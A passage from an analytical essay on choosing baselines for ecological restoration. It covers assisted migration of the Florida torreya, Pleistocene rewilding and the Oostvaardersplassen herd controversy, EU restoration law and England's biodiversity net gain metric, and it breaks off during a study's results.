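Disease now seems the best reason for caution. The Atlanta Botanical Garden and the state of Georgia had planted backup collections of torreyas at two sites in the north Georgia mountains, also outside the native range. Negrón-Ortiz reports that canker has appeared at one of them, Vogel State Park, and warns that the fungus could spread into the southern Appalachians and infect other threatened trees. The garden stopped distributing plants and seeds after finding pathogens on them. Official supervision therefore doesn't remove the risk, though it did lead the garden to check for disease and stop distribution.

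The volunteers report no apparent disease from site visits between 2006 and 2021. But Anderson describes infected trees that develop cankers only when stressed, so healthy-looking trees can still carry the fungus. Torreya Guardians' *Applying the Plant and Seed Microbiome Paradigms* suggests that the fungus may live harmlessly in northern torreyas and even help them. Even if so, the fungus might harm neighbouring species. Laboratory screening before planting would be a cheap precaution, and a test for the fungus has existed since 2020.

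### The wider argument about assisted migration

In *A framework for debate of assisted migration* (2007), Jason McLachlan, Jessica Hellmann and Schwartz distinguished people who would move species widely, people who would move them only under strict conditions, and people who would avoid moving them. Their position depends largely on how many extinctions they expect without intervention and how much they trust ecologists to predict its effects.

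Much of the later work tried to specify the conditions. Hunter's *Climate Change and Moving Species* (2007) proposed judging separately how acceptable the species, the receiving site and the project are. *Assisted colonization and rapid climate change* (2008), by Hoegh-Guldberg, Hughes and colleagues, offered a decision framework that considers the risk of extinction, whether a move is feasible and whether its benefits outweigh its costs. The torreya easily meets the criteria for extinction risk and feasibility, but the fungus makes the benefits and costs of moving it much harder to weigh.

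Anthony Ricciardi and Daniel Simberloff argued in 2009 that such frameworks assume knowledge that ecologists don't have. A species that is harmless in its native range can be destructive elsewhere, and the damage may be irreversible. Even short moves can be dangerous. People introduced red squirrels to Newfoundland in the 1960s, and their competition for conifer cones probably contributed to the decline of the island's native crossbills. Science's *Home, Home Outside the Range?* (2010) quotes Simberloff asking whether advocates planned to move the Earth's roughly seven million species "one at a time". Ricciardi worried that moving species would compete with efforts to protect and restore habitat.

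Schwartz, Hellmann and McLachlan replied that a general rule of precaution was misguided, because leaving a species in place can also cause an irreversible loss. Schwartz could consistently say this and still oppose the torreya plantings, since he was objecting to that particular project. The three seem right to compare both risks methodically, but they don't say how large the risks are.

### How often moved species do harm

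By a common rule of thumb, about one in ten species introduced to the wild establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or roughly one in a hundred overall. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer tested the rule in 2005 on birds, mammals and freshwater fish that people had moved between Europe and North America. They found that about half established themselves and about half of those spread widely, or a quarter overall. The rule is clearly too optimistic for vertebrates, although a species can spread widely without causing harm.

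Moves within a continent are a closer comparison for assisted migration. Jillian Mueller and Hellmann reviewed invasive species in the United States in 2008 and found that far fewer came from elsewhere in North America than from other continents, but those that did were just as likely to have severe effects. Fish and crustaceans were a particular concern. Since nobody knows how many species people have moved within the continent without trouble, these figures don't show how likely any one move is to go wrong.

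The torreya seems unlikely to become invasive because it grows slowly in shade and its large seeds don't travel far. The old groves haven't become invasive, which is reassuring, but their history is too short to rule it out. Ingo Kowarik found that introduced trees that became invasive in the German state of Brandenburg took an average of 170 years to begin spreading.

### Why holding a species in place costs more each year

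A fixed reference works best when conditions vary around a stable average, because a bad year is usually followed by better ones. If the average itself is rising, a manager has to make up a growing difference between the climate a species needs and the climate the site now has. In a simple model, once warming exceeds what the species can tolerate unaided:

**C = k × (bt − m)**

C is the annual cost of keeping the species, b is the warming per year, t is the number of years from now, m is the warming that the species can tolerate without help, and k is the annual cost of offsetting each further degree.

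Suppose a ravine warms by 0.03 °C a year and its rarest tree can tolerate 0.6 °C of warming. Beyond that, watering, shading and replanting cost $100,000 a year for each further degree. Suppose also that annual temperatures used to have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and that the upper limit of the historical range was 1 °C above average.

| Years from now | Warming (°C) | Chance that a year exceeds the old limit | Annual cost | Total spent |
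|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 21% | $0 | $0 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 42% | $30,000 | $165,000 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 66% | $60,000 | $630,000 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 95% | $120,000 | $2,460,000 |

If the manager has $60,000 a year, the tree survives until year 40 and then starts to decline. By then the agency has spent $630,000. The spending may still be worthwhile if it buys time to collect seed or find a treatment for a disease. But a manager who has to match a fixed reference has no reason to plan for the year when costs exceed the budget. Actual costs are unlikely to rise this smoothly, and at some temperature no amount of watering will help.

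### Borrowing a reference from a warmer place

One proposed replacement is to find a place that already has the climate expected at a site, and use that place's ecosystem as the reference. Foresters choose seed in a similar way. British Columbia, for example, matches the climate where tree seed originated to the climate expected at the planting site.

The method gives managers a real place to visit and measure, but the match is often poor. In 2019, Matthew Fitzpatrick and Robert Dunn compared the projected climates of 540 North American urban areas in the 2080s with today's climates. Under high emissions, the closest match for a city was on average about 850 kilometres away, and many cities had no close match. Places with the same temperature and rainfall can also differ in soil, day length and pests.

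This approach would do little for the torreya. The reference for a ravine on the Apalachicola would be somewhere hotter, where no torreyas grow. The reference for a valley in North Carolina would be somewhere farther south, but torreyas occupy so little land that they almost certainly don't grow there either. References chosen this way reproduce the present distribution of species, including gaps that exist only because a tree's seeds never reached them.

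### Restoring functions instead of a list of species

Shen and Normand (2025), in *Nature restoration legislation means redefining targets and forecasting progress*, propose restoring missing ecological processes that can withstand future conditions. They would use history to learn which functions a place used to have, without requiring the same species to perform them. They cite one review that found more than 90 per cent of restoration projects measured success against existing sites, and another that found restored ecosystems rarely reach their reference condition.

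A target that managers can reach is more useful than one they will always miss. But a functional target has the same weakness as Costanza's health index, because common species can often perform the same functions as a rare one. So few torreyas are left that a manager could probably restore shade, soil and nutrient cycling in the ravines without planting any. If people want the tree to survive, the target has to include the species explicitly.

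Shen and Normand also want agencies to predict the outcome of a project before it starts, then compare its progress with the forecast and adjust. Since a forest can take decades to recover, they would count a project as successful if an accurate prediction shows that it will eventually do good. They acknowledge that current prediction methods are limited. Until those methods improve, an agency could meet its target with optimistic forecasts, and the forecasters might retire before anyone could check their predictions.

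### Resist, accept or direct

The US National Park Service and its partners have adopted a framework with three kinds of response to change. Managers can resist a change to keep or restore past conditions, accept it without intervening, or direct it towards a new condition they prefer. For the torreya, resisting means treating disease and replanting the tree in the Florida ravines, accepting means letting it disappear from the ravines, and directing could mean establishing it in the Appalachians.

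The framework makes it easier to admit that preserving past conditions is only one option, but it doesn't supply a target. Managers who resist change still need a reference, and those who direct it still have to decide what they want. The right answer can also change over time. In the invented ravine, resisting is cheap for 30 years and unaffordable after 40, so a sensible manager might resist now while testing new sites.

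"Accept" is the easiest option to abuse, because it can look the same as neglect from outside. The framework's proponents describe acceptance as a deliberate decision, but the framework has no way to enforce this. An agency would have to record the decision before the loss, explain what it expects to lose, and show that a reasonable effort to resist would fail. It would also have to keep monitoring and state what evidence would make it reconsider. A lack of money is a reason to stop, but the agency should say so and not attribute the loss to the climate.

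The torreya shows how people can accept the loss of a wild population by default, without formally deciding to. Anderson reports that cuts to federal recovery funding have ended the grants the Florida Native Plant Society relied on for its torreya work. The official goal is still recovery in the native range, but there is less money to pursue it.

### Novel ecosystems

From 2006, the ecologist Richard Hobbs and colleagues took acceptance further, arguing that people have changed some places so much that restoring the earlier ecosystem is no longer practical, and that managers should consider the value of these "novel ecosystems" as they are. A novel ecosystem contains new combinations of species or conditions that people brought about, and it sustains itself without intensive management. In Puerto Rico, for instance, the introduced African tulip tree has formed forests on abandoned farmland,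 and native trees have grown up beneath it.

In a 2014 critique, Carolina Murcia and colleagues, including Simberloff, objected that the definition was too vague to apply consistently, and that its supporters had not shown that ecosystems cross thresholds beyond which restoration is impossible. Often the real obstacle is money or politics, so calling a damaged forest "novel" could give a government an excuse not to repair it, or a mining company an excuse to leave a new kind of ecosystem behind.

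Hobbs, Eric Higgs and James Harris replied that these ecosystems exist whatever ecologists call them, and that managers must decide what to do with them. They did not want to abandon restoration where it could work. That answers the charge of defeatism, but Murcia's group has the stronger argument about thresholds. If clearing introduced trees from a valley would cost $5 million and the agency has $1 million, the forest is beyond repair only at the present budget. Calling such a forest "novel" can be accurate, but it does not show that anyone should stop trying to restore it.

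It is also unclear whether the concept applies to the torreya. A self-sustaining grove in North Carolina might count as part of a novel ecosystem, or of a restored one if Barlow is right about the ice ages. Whether the grove spreads disease matters more than which label is correct.

### The American rule on experimental populations

The US Endangered Species Act lets the government release a listed species as an "experimental population" with looser legal protection. This can make landowners more willing to have the species nearby. The Fish and Wildlife Service's old rules confined these releases to the species' probable historical range, unless its main habitat had been irreversibly altered or destroyed. In June 2023 the Interior Department announced that it was dropping the restriction, explaining that the original rules predated a full understanding of climate change.

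Barlow welcomed the change but complained that the government had not recognized prehistoric ranges. That omission seems sensible, because officials can now consider whether a species would survive at a new site, and they don't first have to prove that it grew there before the last ice age.

The 2023 rule appears to still be in force. The changes to the Act's regulations that the government proposed in November 2025 did not include it, and Negrón-Ortiz's March 2026 review still suggests that torreyas already moved elsewhere could be evaluated as an experimental population. But an official move is allowed only if efforts within the native range have proved ineffective, the new site is the only place safe from the threats that endangered the tree, and the move brings a net gain for the species. Canker is already in north Georgia, so it would be hard to show that any site in the region is safe.

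### Europe's restoration law

The EU Nature Restoration Regulation took effect in August 2024. It requires the EU as a whole to put restoration measures in place on at least 20 per cent of its land and 20 per cent of its sea by 2030. Each country must also put measures in place on at least 30 per cent of the area of listed habitats that is not in good condition, rising to 60 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2050. A habitat is in good condition if its structure, functions and typical species reflect a "high level of ecological integrity, stability and resilience". Because the definition includes typical species, a country can't meet it through functions alone, which is the approach Shen and Normand might prefer.

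The regulation also sets a "favourable reference area" for each habitat, which is the minimum area needed for the habitat and its typical species to remain viable in the long term. Countries must consider both records of where the habitat used to be and projected changes in climate. The European Commission's proposal specified documented losses over at least the past 70 years, but the final text gives no number of years. Two countries with similar records could therefore look back to different dates and restore different amounts of bog.

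Countries must generally keep restored habitats improving until they are in good condition, and then prevent significant deterioration. The regulation excuses failures caused by "unavoidable habitat transformations which are directly caused by climate change". This exception allows for habitats that will change however well people manage them, but applying it requires a counterfactual baseline. Suppose a country loses 40 hectares of fen, and a model shows that it would have lost 25 to drier summers even if it had blocked every drainage ditch. The exception should then cover 25 hectares, and the country should be responsible for the other 15. A government that never blocked the ditches has an incentive to choose a model that attributes all 40 to the climate.

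Countries have to quantify these references in their national restoration plans. They had to submit drafts by 1 September 2026, and the Commission then has six months to assess each one.

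## Oostvaardersplassen and Pleistocene rewilding

Paul Martin, who had argued for planting the torreya farther north, also co-wrote a proposal to release elephants, cheetahs and lions in North America. The plan was an ambitious form of rewilding, which means restoring ecological processes, often with large animals, and then reducing human control. Pleistocene rewilding uses a baseline from before the continent lost most of its largest mammals. The US refuge agency chose the year 800 to rule out baselines of this sort. Nobody has tried Pleistocene rewilding with elephants, but managers at Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve that was under water until the 1960s, used cattle and horses as substitutes for extinct wild herds and let the food supply limit the animals' numbers.

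### The case for a baseline 13,000 years ago

*Re-wilding North America* (Donlan et al., 2005) pointed out that American conservationists routinely use Columbus's arrival in 1492 as their benchmark. It called the arrival of the first people from Eurasia, about 13,000 years ago, "a less arbitrary baseline". Until then, mammals on every continent had a similar spread of body sizes, but North America went on to lose most of its large species. Donlan's group thought that people were probably at least partly responsible and therefore had a duty to repair the damage. The lost animals had also shaped the survivors. The pronghorn, for example, almost certainly owes its speed to an extinct American cheetah.

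The reason for this baseline combines the arrival of people with the extinctions, which may have happened much later. Fossil footprints at White Sands, New Mexico, suggest that people were in North America at least 21,000 years ago. If so, they lived alongside mammoths for thousands of years, and the baseline has to be set by the extinctions rather than by the arrival of people. The duty to repair also depends on how much of the loss people caused and how much was due to the changing climate at the end of the ice age, which researchers still dispute. The plan would bring back the animals' roles in today's climate and vegetation, a combination that has never existed. Nobody proposes to restore everything from the baseline period, when ice still covered much of Canada.

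### Living substitutes for extinct animals

Since most of the animals are extinct, Donlan's group proposed using living species as proxies to fill the same ecological roles. The candidates vary considerably in how closely they match the originals.

| Candidate | Animal it would replace | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Bolson tortoise | None, since it survives in northern Mexico | Same species |
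| Horses and asses | Extinct American horses | Close relatives |
| Camels | Extinct American camels | Same family |
| Asian and African elephants | Mammoths and mastodons | Same family as mammoths, more distant from mastodons |
| African lion | American lion | Close relative |
| African cheetah | American cheetah | Similar build, but DNA suggests that the American animal was closer to the puma |

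The group wanted to begin with the tortoise, which weighs 50 kilograms and used to live across the Chihuahuan Desert. Elephants and big cats would come much later and behind fences. The 2006 version of the proposal, in *The American Naturalist*, set out the argument in more detail.

Dustin Rubenstein and three colleagues criticized the plan the same year. Rubenstein repeated two of their objections in *Rewilding Rebuttal*, a letter to a magazine. He wrote that American ecosystems have evolved since the Pleistocene and that nobody can predict what exotic large animals would do to them. The group preferred to return native species to places that had recently lost them. Tim Caro, who had studied cheetahs in Tanzania, called the plan a "gambit" in 2007. In 2009 he and Paul Sherman warned that rewilding could cause ecological problems instead of solving them.

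The objection about evolution is weaker, because 13,000 years is only about 40 generations for a tree that lives three centuries, and pronghorns still run faster than they need to escape living predators. The objection about prediction is harder to answer, because plants and animals have spread and mixed since the ice age, and elephants would now be feeding in communities that didn't exist when mammoths were alive.

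The best evidence for proxies comes from a much smaller experiment on Île aux Aigrettes, a 26-hectare islet off Mauritius, where conservationists released giant tortoises from Aldabra to replace an extinct local species. The tortoises ate the fruit of a critically endangered ebony tree and spread its seeds, and seedlings came up in places where the tree had disappeared. This shows that a substitute species can restore a lost ecological process. But if something went wrong, a herd of elephants in Texas would be much harder to remove than tortoises on a small islet.

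### Vera's half-open Europe

In the usual account, closed forest covered most of lowland Europe after the last ice age until farmers cleared it. The Dutch biologist Frans Vera argued in *Grazing Ecology and Forest History* (2000) that wild cattle, horses, bison and deer had kept much of the land half open. In the cycle he described, thorny shrubs invade grassland because animals avoid eating them, and the thorns protect oak seedlings from grazing. The oaks grow into a grove and shade out the shrubs. Animals then eat any seedlings that sprout beneath the trees, so grass returns when the old oaks die. Because different patches are at different stages, the land is a shifting mixture of grass, scrub and woodland.

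Vera relied heavily on oak and hazel to argue that the forest could not have been closed, because both need plenty of light to regenerate and their pollen is common in mud from the period. In 2005 Fraser Mitchell tested this by comparing the mainland with Ireland, which had no wild cattle, bison or elk after the ice age. If large grazers had kept the mainland open enough for oak and hazel, both trees should have done worse in Ireland. Mitchell found that they persisted there too, and that the pollen indicated mostly closed forest in both places. Something other than large grazers, such as storms or fire, must have let in enough light.

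Converting pollen percentages into plant cover is difficult because some plants release much more pollen than others. Suppose pine releases ten times as much as grass from the same area. If a sample contains 80 per cent pine pollen and 20 per cent grass pollen, dividing the pine figure by ten gives a ratio of 8 to 20, so pine covered only 29 per cent of the land. A method called REVEALS makes this correction for many plants at once and allows for how far each kind of pollen travels.

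In 2023, Elena Pearce and colleagues applied REVEALS to 96 pollen records from the last interglacial, a warm period from 129,000 to 116,000 years ago. Europe then had elephants and rhinoceroses, and modern humans had not yet spread there. Light woodland and open vegetation together covered more than half the land on average. Their share varied widely from place to place, and climate explained only part of the variation, which the researchers took as a sign that disturbance mattered.

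That seriously challenges the idea that temperate Europe is naturally covered in closed forest, but it doesn't show that Vera was right about the grazers. Much of the light woodland was hazel, and Mitchell's Irish results show that hazel can be common without large herbivores. It is also hard to tell from pollen whether elephants or storms opened the woodland. Fossil beetles offer more direct evidence. In 2014 Christopher Sandom and colleagues reported that British deposits from the last interglacial contain many beetles that live on the dung of large animals, while deposits from the first few thousand years after the last ice age contain fewer of them and more signs of closed forest.

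In 2025 Anastasia Nikulina and colleagues simulated the effects of climate, large animals, natural fires and people on European vegetation. They concluded that people had probably altered it through hunting and burning long before farming began, and that even Neanderthals may have had some effect. A baseline from before *Homo sapiens* may therefore still include human influence.

On current evidence, lowland Europe was probably fairly open in the last interglacial and more heavily wooded just before farming. Vera's claim was about the later period, so the newer evidence supports a version of his idea only if the baseline moves back more than 100,000 years, to a time when the grazers included elephants.

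### A reserve on the bed of a lake

Dutch engineers finished draining southern Flevoland, part of a former arm of the sea, in 1968. The lowest corner, between the new towns of Almere and Lelystad, was meant for industry. According to Omroep Flevoland's *Oostvaardersplassen is 40 jaar 'Staatsnatuurmonument', gaf ruim baan aan de natuurontwikkeling*, it was too wet, and a marsh developed on its own. Great egrets, then a sensation in the Netherlands, nested there in the late 1970s. The government put an embankment around the wettest 3,600 hectares to hold the water in, although its agricultural staff thought this was nonsense.

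Restorers usually ask what a place used to be like. The Oostvaardersplassen had been open water for many centuries, so restoring it faithfully would have meant flooding it again. The reserve's supporters instead used as their guide the birds that had turned up there and a theory about what marshes elsewhere in Europe had once been like.

The marsh's other birds depended on greylag geese. Frank Berendse, a retired professor at Wageningen University, explains in Correio Braziliense's *O experimento na Holanda que transformou santuário de animais em campo* (2026) that the geese came to the reedbeds in May and June to moult. They ate reeds, which opened pools of clear water that other marsh birds used. But geese also need short grass, and willows were starting to take over the drier land beside the marsh. Vera, who published an article in 1979 calling the Oostvaardersplassen a unique ecological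 experiment, wanted large grazers to keep that land open.

The state authority for the new polders brought in Heck cattle in 1983 and konik horses in 1984, and its successor added red deer in 1992. Staatsbosbeheer, the Dutch state forestry service, took over the reserve in 1996. German zookeepers had bred Heck cattle in the 1920s and 1930s to look like the aurochs, Europe's extinct wild ox, so the cattle were proxies in Donlan's sense. The managers mostly left the animals alone, on the principle that people should supply the key species and the right conditions and leave the rest to natural processes.

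### From 100 animals to more than 5,000

In *Een Kafkaverhaal*, a history of the controversy, Tukker writes that about 100 animals were introduced and that the population was more than 5,000 thirty years later. On fertile clay with no wolves, the population therefore grew by an average of roughly 14 per cent a year.

Ottburg, Lammertsma and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what happened to the plants and birds in *Wetenschappelijke review beleidskader Oostvaardersplassen*, a review commissioned by the province of Flevoland. From 1996 the grazed part of the reserve lost most of its trees and shrubs and became a short, even lawn. Many breeding birds declined there, including bluethroats and sedge warblers in the scrub and reeds, and skylarks and meadow pipits in the grass. Barnacle geese did well. Managers had introduced cattle partly to make grassland for geese, but the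 geese ended up competing with the cattle for food. They kept some of the grass below two centimetres in winter and spring, which was hard on the cattle because cattle feed best on grass between 9 and 16 centimetres tall.

The marsh also had problems, but most had other causes. Its water level had become too stable, greylag geese were eating reeds all year instead of only while moulting, and large fish had replaced the small ones that wading birds eat. Removing cattle and horses from the grassland would do little to fix these problems.

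The reserve produced the grassland of Vera's cycle but hardly any of the scrub or groves. Earlier research there, cited by Ottburg and colleagues, found that trees and shrubs could survive only where there was less than one large grazer per two hectares. In a 2024 computer simulation, trees established themselves when hard winters killed enough of the unmanaged herds. If that is right, mass starvation was a necessary part of the experiment, because only a population crash would give young trees a few years to grow out of the grazers' reach. The lack of scrub and groves isn't decisive evidence against Vera's account of prehistoric Europe, because the reserve was small and fenced and began with few of the thorny shrubs his cycle needs.

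### The winter of 2017–18

After a run of mild winters, the reserve held 5,230 deer, horses and cattle. DutchNews.nl's *Flevoland province backs plan to cull 1,000 Oostvaardersplassen deer* (2018) reported that more than half of them died that winter and that foresters shot most of the dead. By most accounts, they shot about nine in ten. Under a policy that grew out of earlier disputes, rangers shot animals they expected to starve, to spare them the last weeks.

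Passengers on the railway beside the reserve could see the carcasses. Protesters threw hay over the fence, and some people threatened the rangers. In 2013 a film about the same herds, *De Nieuwe Wildernis* ("The New Wilderness"), had drawn more than 700,000 people to Dutch cinemas, according to a timeline in *Renewal EDPA*.

Defenders of the policy argued that food limits wild herds everywhere, and that most wild animals die young or hungry. Unlike most Dutch cattle, the grazers at Oostvaardersplassen lived in natural family groups, chose their own mates and spent years outdoors. Defenders also argued that low numbers after a bad winter would give the vegetation time to recover.

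The critics' best reply was that the fence stopped hungry deer and horses from leaving the exposed plain for woods or higher ground before the worst of the winter. The animals were also there only because people had put them there. A keeper who shuts cattle in a field has a duty to feed them, and critics saw no reason why calling the cattle wild should end that duty.

Vera's side could answer that the fence was never meant to be permanent. Planners had intended to build a corridor to woodland farther south-east, but the national government withdrew its support in 2010. The government therefore bears some of the blame, but that doesn't justify the policy as the managers carried it out. An argument from natural processes has to hold for the reserve as it was, and the animals there could not leave. A corridor would also have delayed the problem more than solved it, since the herds could have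 grown to fill the extra land.

The lack of predators is a less convincing complaint, at least on welfare grounds. Wolves would have killed calves and weak deer and spread the deaths over the year. They might also have kept the herds moving, which would have helped young trees. But they probably couldn't have kept thousands of cattle, horses and deer far below the number the food supply could support, and being killed by wolves is hardly kinder than being shot. Adding wolves would make the reserve more natural, but it wouldn't satisfy people who object mainly to the suffering.

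### The cap on numbers

In April 2018, a committee led by the politician Pieter van Geel recommended cutting the herds to about 1,100 animals in spring and allowing about 1,500 in autumn. It also recommended more shelter, wetter land and better access for visitors. The province adopted the advice in July. In his foreword to the report (Externe Begeleidingscommissie beheer Oostvaardersplassen, 2018), van Geel wrote that politicians are the only people who have to compare apples and pears.

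The ecologist Han Olff, who had served on an earlier international committee on the reserve, told the animal-protection magazine Argus (2018) that the advice served a political wish for more recreation and fewer grazers, and that nobody had worked out its ecological consequences. The committee's figures partly support his criticism. It set its autumn limit for 1,080 hectares of grazing land, where 1,100 animals would amount to about one per hectare, twice the density at which trees and shrubs can persist. Even on double the area, the density would be slightly too high. Ottburg and colleagues doubt that woody plants will establish themselves under the present herds, although a half-open landscape was one of the reasons for reducing them.

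The cap also doesn't end the killing. If 1,500 animals in autumn must be reduced to 1,100 by spring, 400 must die or leave every year. Over eight years that is 3,200, roughly as many as died in the winter of 2017–18. Staatsbosbeheer shoots surplus cattle and deer, and moves surplus horses elsewhere or sends them to slaughter if nobody will take them. People who object to starvation can reasonably prefer this, though it may not satisfy those who object to killing healthy animals.

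A legal challenge by opponents of the cull delayed the shooting of deer at first, and the reduction began in 2019. Ottburg and colleagues report that further cases depended on whether the cull threatened the red deer's conservation status. As a result, managers may shoot deer only if the population remains secure, though the province was still waiting for a final ruling in November 2025. A common guideline recommends 400 red deer in a population that can mix with others, but 4,000 in an isolated one. The target for this fenced reserve is about 500. The deer are genetically diverse and show no signs of inbreeding so far, so the danger of inbreeding is distant, but the fence again makes the policy harder to defend.

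How close the reserve is to its target depends on which count is used. NL Times' *After years of culling* reported that the herds had fallen to 1,100, including about 500 deer. Ottburg and colleagues put the spring population at about 825 deer, 300 horses and 300 cattle, or 1,425 in all. Helicopter crews can miss deer hidden in the marsh, and thermal cameras tend to find more.

### What has happened to the birds

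From about 2018 managers also lowered the water in the western half of the marsh, so that reeds could regrow on the exposed mud. They had done the same between 1987 and 1992, so even in its hands-off years the reserve was never free from human control. By 2024 new reeds had spread across 1,290 hectares, but so thinly that they equalled 418 hectares of full cover. The managers began refilling the marsh on 31 October 2025.

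European law sets targets for 14 breeding birds in the reserve. By late 2025 the reserve was meeting three of them, for the great egret, the marsh harrier and the bluethroat. It narrowly missed two more and fell short on the other nine. Of 19 species that visit without breeding, 11 met their targets and two others met theirs for roosting but not for feeding. The spoonbill target is 160 pairs, but no spoonbills have bred there since 2020.

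It is hard to tell from these results whether fewer grazers help, because the managers drained much of the marsh during the same years. Spoonbills avoid nesting where foxes can walk to them, so drying out the reedbeds was likely to drive them away for a time. The evidence from the grassland is clearer. The numbers of species and breeding pairs there had both risen by 2022, after years of decline, as the grass grew taller and plants returned to the edges of the pools. Four bird species that had disappeared from the reserve, including the little bittern and the spotted crake, have returned in very small numbers.

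Ottburg and colleagues find it remarkable that nobody regularly counts the small mammals, insects, fish and amphibians that the birds eat. If a target species fails to recover, the managers will not know whether it lacks food.

### Three standards for one reserve

| Standard | What it compares the reserve with | Before 2018 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural process | A place that runs without people | Fairly good, apart from the fence, the shooting and the control of water | Worse, since people limit the herds, plant trees and provide food when needed |
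| Protected birds | A target number for each species | Good for barnacle geese, poor for many birds of reeds and scrub | Mixed, with some recovery in the grassland |
| Animal welfare | A well-fed animal with shelter and some freedom | Poor in hard winters | Good |

The same event could be a success or a failure, depending on the standard used. In the winter of 2017–18, a food shortage sharply reduced the herds, which the process standard allowed. The deaths probably benefited birds that live in tall grass, but thousands of animals had gone hungry. The official plan included commitments to both natural processes and bird protection, on the assumption that the first would produce the second. It contained no instructions for what to do if natural processes did not protect the birds.

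Adopting a single standard still leaves some conflicts. Among the protected birds, geese need short grass, while harriers hunt voles in longer grass. The province's idea of welfare includes natural behaviour, social groups and freedom of choice as well as food. The old regime did rather well on the first three. Yearly removals can break up the social groups that the policy is supposed to protect.

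The most exact welfare measure is a body condition score, from 1 (very poor) through 3 (ideal) to 5 (much too fat). Staatsbosbeheer feeds cattle or horses if the herd's average falls to 2 or below, or if it is dropping in exceptional weather. Rangers also shoot animals in very poor condition. Suppose 60 cattle score 3 and 40 score 1. The average is 2.2, too high to require feeding, and if rangers shoot the 40 thin animals, it rises to 3. The cattle's actual scores have improved greatly since 2018, most likely because each animal has more to eat, but an average alone couldn't prove that this was the cause.

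The process standard also faces a problem raised by Eric Katz, who calls rewilding a paradox because people must interfere with a place to free it from interference. He had already argued that restored nature is an artefact, and his main example of the paradox is Oostvaardersplassen, with its artificial land and back-bred cattle. *Herding Katz*, a philosophical reply, distinguishes a place's history of developing on its own from its present freedom from human control. People can't restore an unbroken history, but they can stop controlling a place. Judged by freedom from control, the reserve was wilder in 2010 than in 2025, even though its land was artificial in both years. The reply is persuasive about what wildness means, but it gives no reason to value wildness above the condition of the animals.

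The reserve had no history as land when it began, but its managers now have a historical baseline about thirty years old. When Ottburg and colleagues ask whether the present herds will allow enough variety in the vegetation, they compare it with the variety of the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the first cattle arrived and shortly before the trees declined. Managers are trying to reach that baseline partly by planting, and have put in about 5,000 trees and 10,000 shrubs behind fences that keep the grazers out.

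By 2026, clumps of elder, willow and hawthorn were growing on what had been bare plain. Correio Braziliense reports that some people still want the reserve left alone. Ottburg and colleagues think 2029 is the earliest sensible date to judge whether the number of grazers is right.

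## England's biodiversity metric: a score used as a target

English law reduces the wildlife value of a building site to a number of biodiversity units, and developers must show that this number will rise by at least 10 per cent. Under the *Environment Act 2021*, nearly every planning permission carries this condition, and building can't begin until the local planning authority has approved a plan for meeting it. The duty has applied to major developments since 12 February 2024 and to small ones since 2 April 2024, according to Lancashire County Council's *Mandatory biodiversity net gain (BNG)*. Many firms therefore have a financial reason to find the cheapest way to raise the score.

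### How a field becomes a number

Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), from the British environment department, explains the calculation:

**Units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance**

Area is in hectares. Distinctiveness depends on the type of habitat and ranges from 0 for tarmac to 8 for the rarest and most threatened habitats. Condition usually runs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Strategic significance adds 15 per cent if new habitat follows the area's published plan for nature recovery. The calculation tool then reduces the value of promised habitat to allow for the difficulty of the work and the years it will take. Habitat in a neighbouring district may count for 75 per cent of its value, and habitat farther away for half.

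In an invented example, a developer plans to build housing on seven hectares of a ten-hectare field of sown grass in poor condition, and to create more varied grassland on the other three. Without a detailed plan, Defra by default treats 70 per cent of housing land as sealed surface and 30 per cent as garden. In this example, the allowances for difficulty and delay reduce the score of all new habitat by a fifth.

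| Habitat | Hectares | Distinctiveness | Condition | Allowance for risk | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** sown grass | 10 | 2 | 1 | none | **20** |
| After: buildings and paving | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| After: gardens | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.36 |
| After: neutral grassland | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| **After: total** | **10** | | | | **22.56** |

The plan passes with a gain of 12.8 per cent, although buildings and paving will cover nearly half the field. The result depends heavily on how the surveyor graded the condition of the original grass. If the surveyor had graded it moderate, the field would have started with 40 units, and the same plan would have produced a 44 per cent loss.

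### The baseline is the day of the application

Under the Act, a site's baseline is normally its value on the date of the planning application. If this field was a flower-rich hay meadow in 1940, it could have scored 24 units per hectare, or 240 in all. The developer would still report a gain, even though the finished development would have about 9 per cent of those units.

It is reasonable to use a site's condition just before development as the baseline, because the developer didn't plough up the meadow that was once there, and a surveyor can inspect the field today but not as it was in 1940. With this baseline, however, the duty tests only whether a site is better after development than before. Every development in the country could pass, and there could still be far less wildlife than there was a lifetime ago.

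A recent baseline also gives landowners a reason to damage land before they apply. Suppose the ten hectares are neutral grassland in moderate condition, worth 80 units. A developer would have to deliver 88 units. If the owner first sprays and resows the field, the baseline falls to 20 units and the requirement to 22. At an assumed price of £25,000 per unit, this saves £1.65 million.

To prevent this, if activities without planning permission lowered a site's value on or after 30 January 2020, the Act sets the baseline at the site's value immediately before the damage. The cutoff is the day the government introduced the bill, so owners couldn't use the two years of parliamentary debate to clear land and lower the baseline. The rule applies whatever the owner's reason, so councils don't have to prove intent. Lancashire County Council gives a later date, 25 August 2023, for land degraded with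 planning permission.

Defra tells surveyors to reconstruct the lost habitat from records, aerial images and old field surveys, and to assume a higher condition unless there is evidence against it. If an owner has felled a wood and nobody knows what kind it was, the developer must compensate as though it were of high distinctiveness, so destroying the evidence doesn't help. The Act also protects land already registered as a compensation site by including the promised habitat in the land's baseline, so a later developer must compensate for that habitat even if it hasn't grown yet.

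The reset applies only to "activities", which may not include letting a meadow deteriorate by no longer mowing it, and it never covers damage from before 2020. But the date is fixed, so this part of the baseline can't move forward as the land gets worse.

### What the first developers promised

Some councils required a net gain before national law did. *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues, 2021) uses assessments from six of these councils, covering January 2020 to February 2021. Of 90 projects that referred to an assessment, 55 gave enough information to use. The researchers dropped seven of these, mostly because the council had refused permission. The remaining 48 covered about 1,000 hectares.

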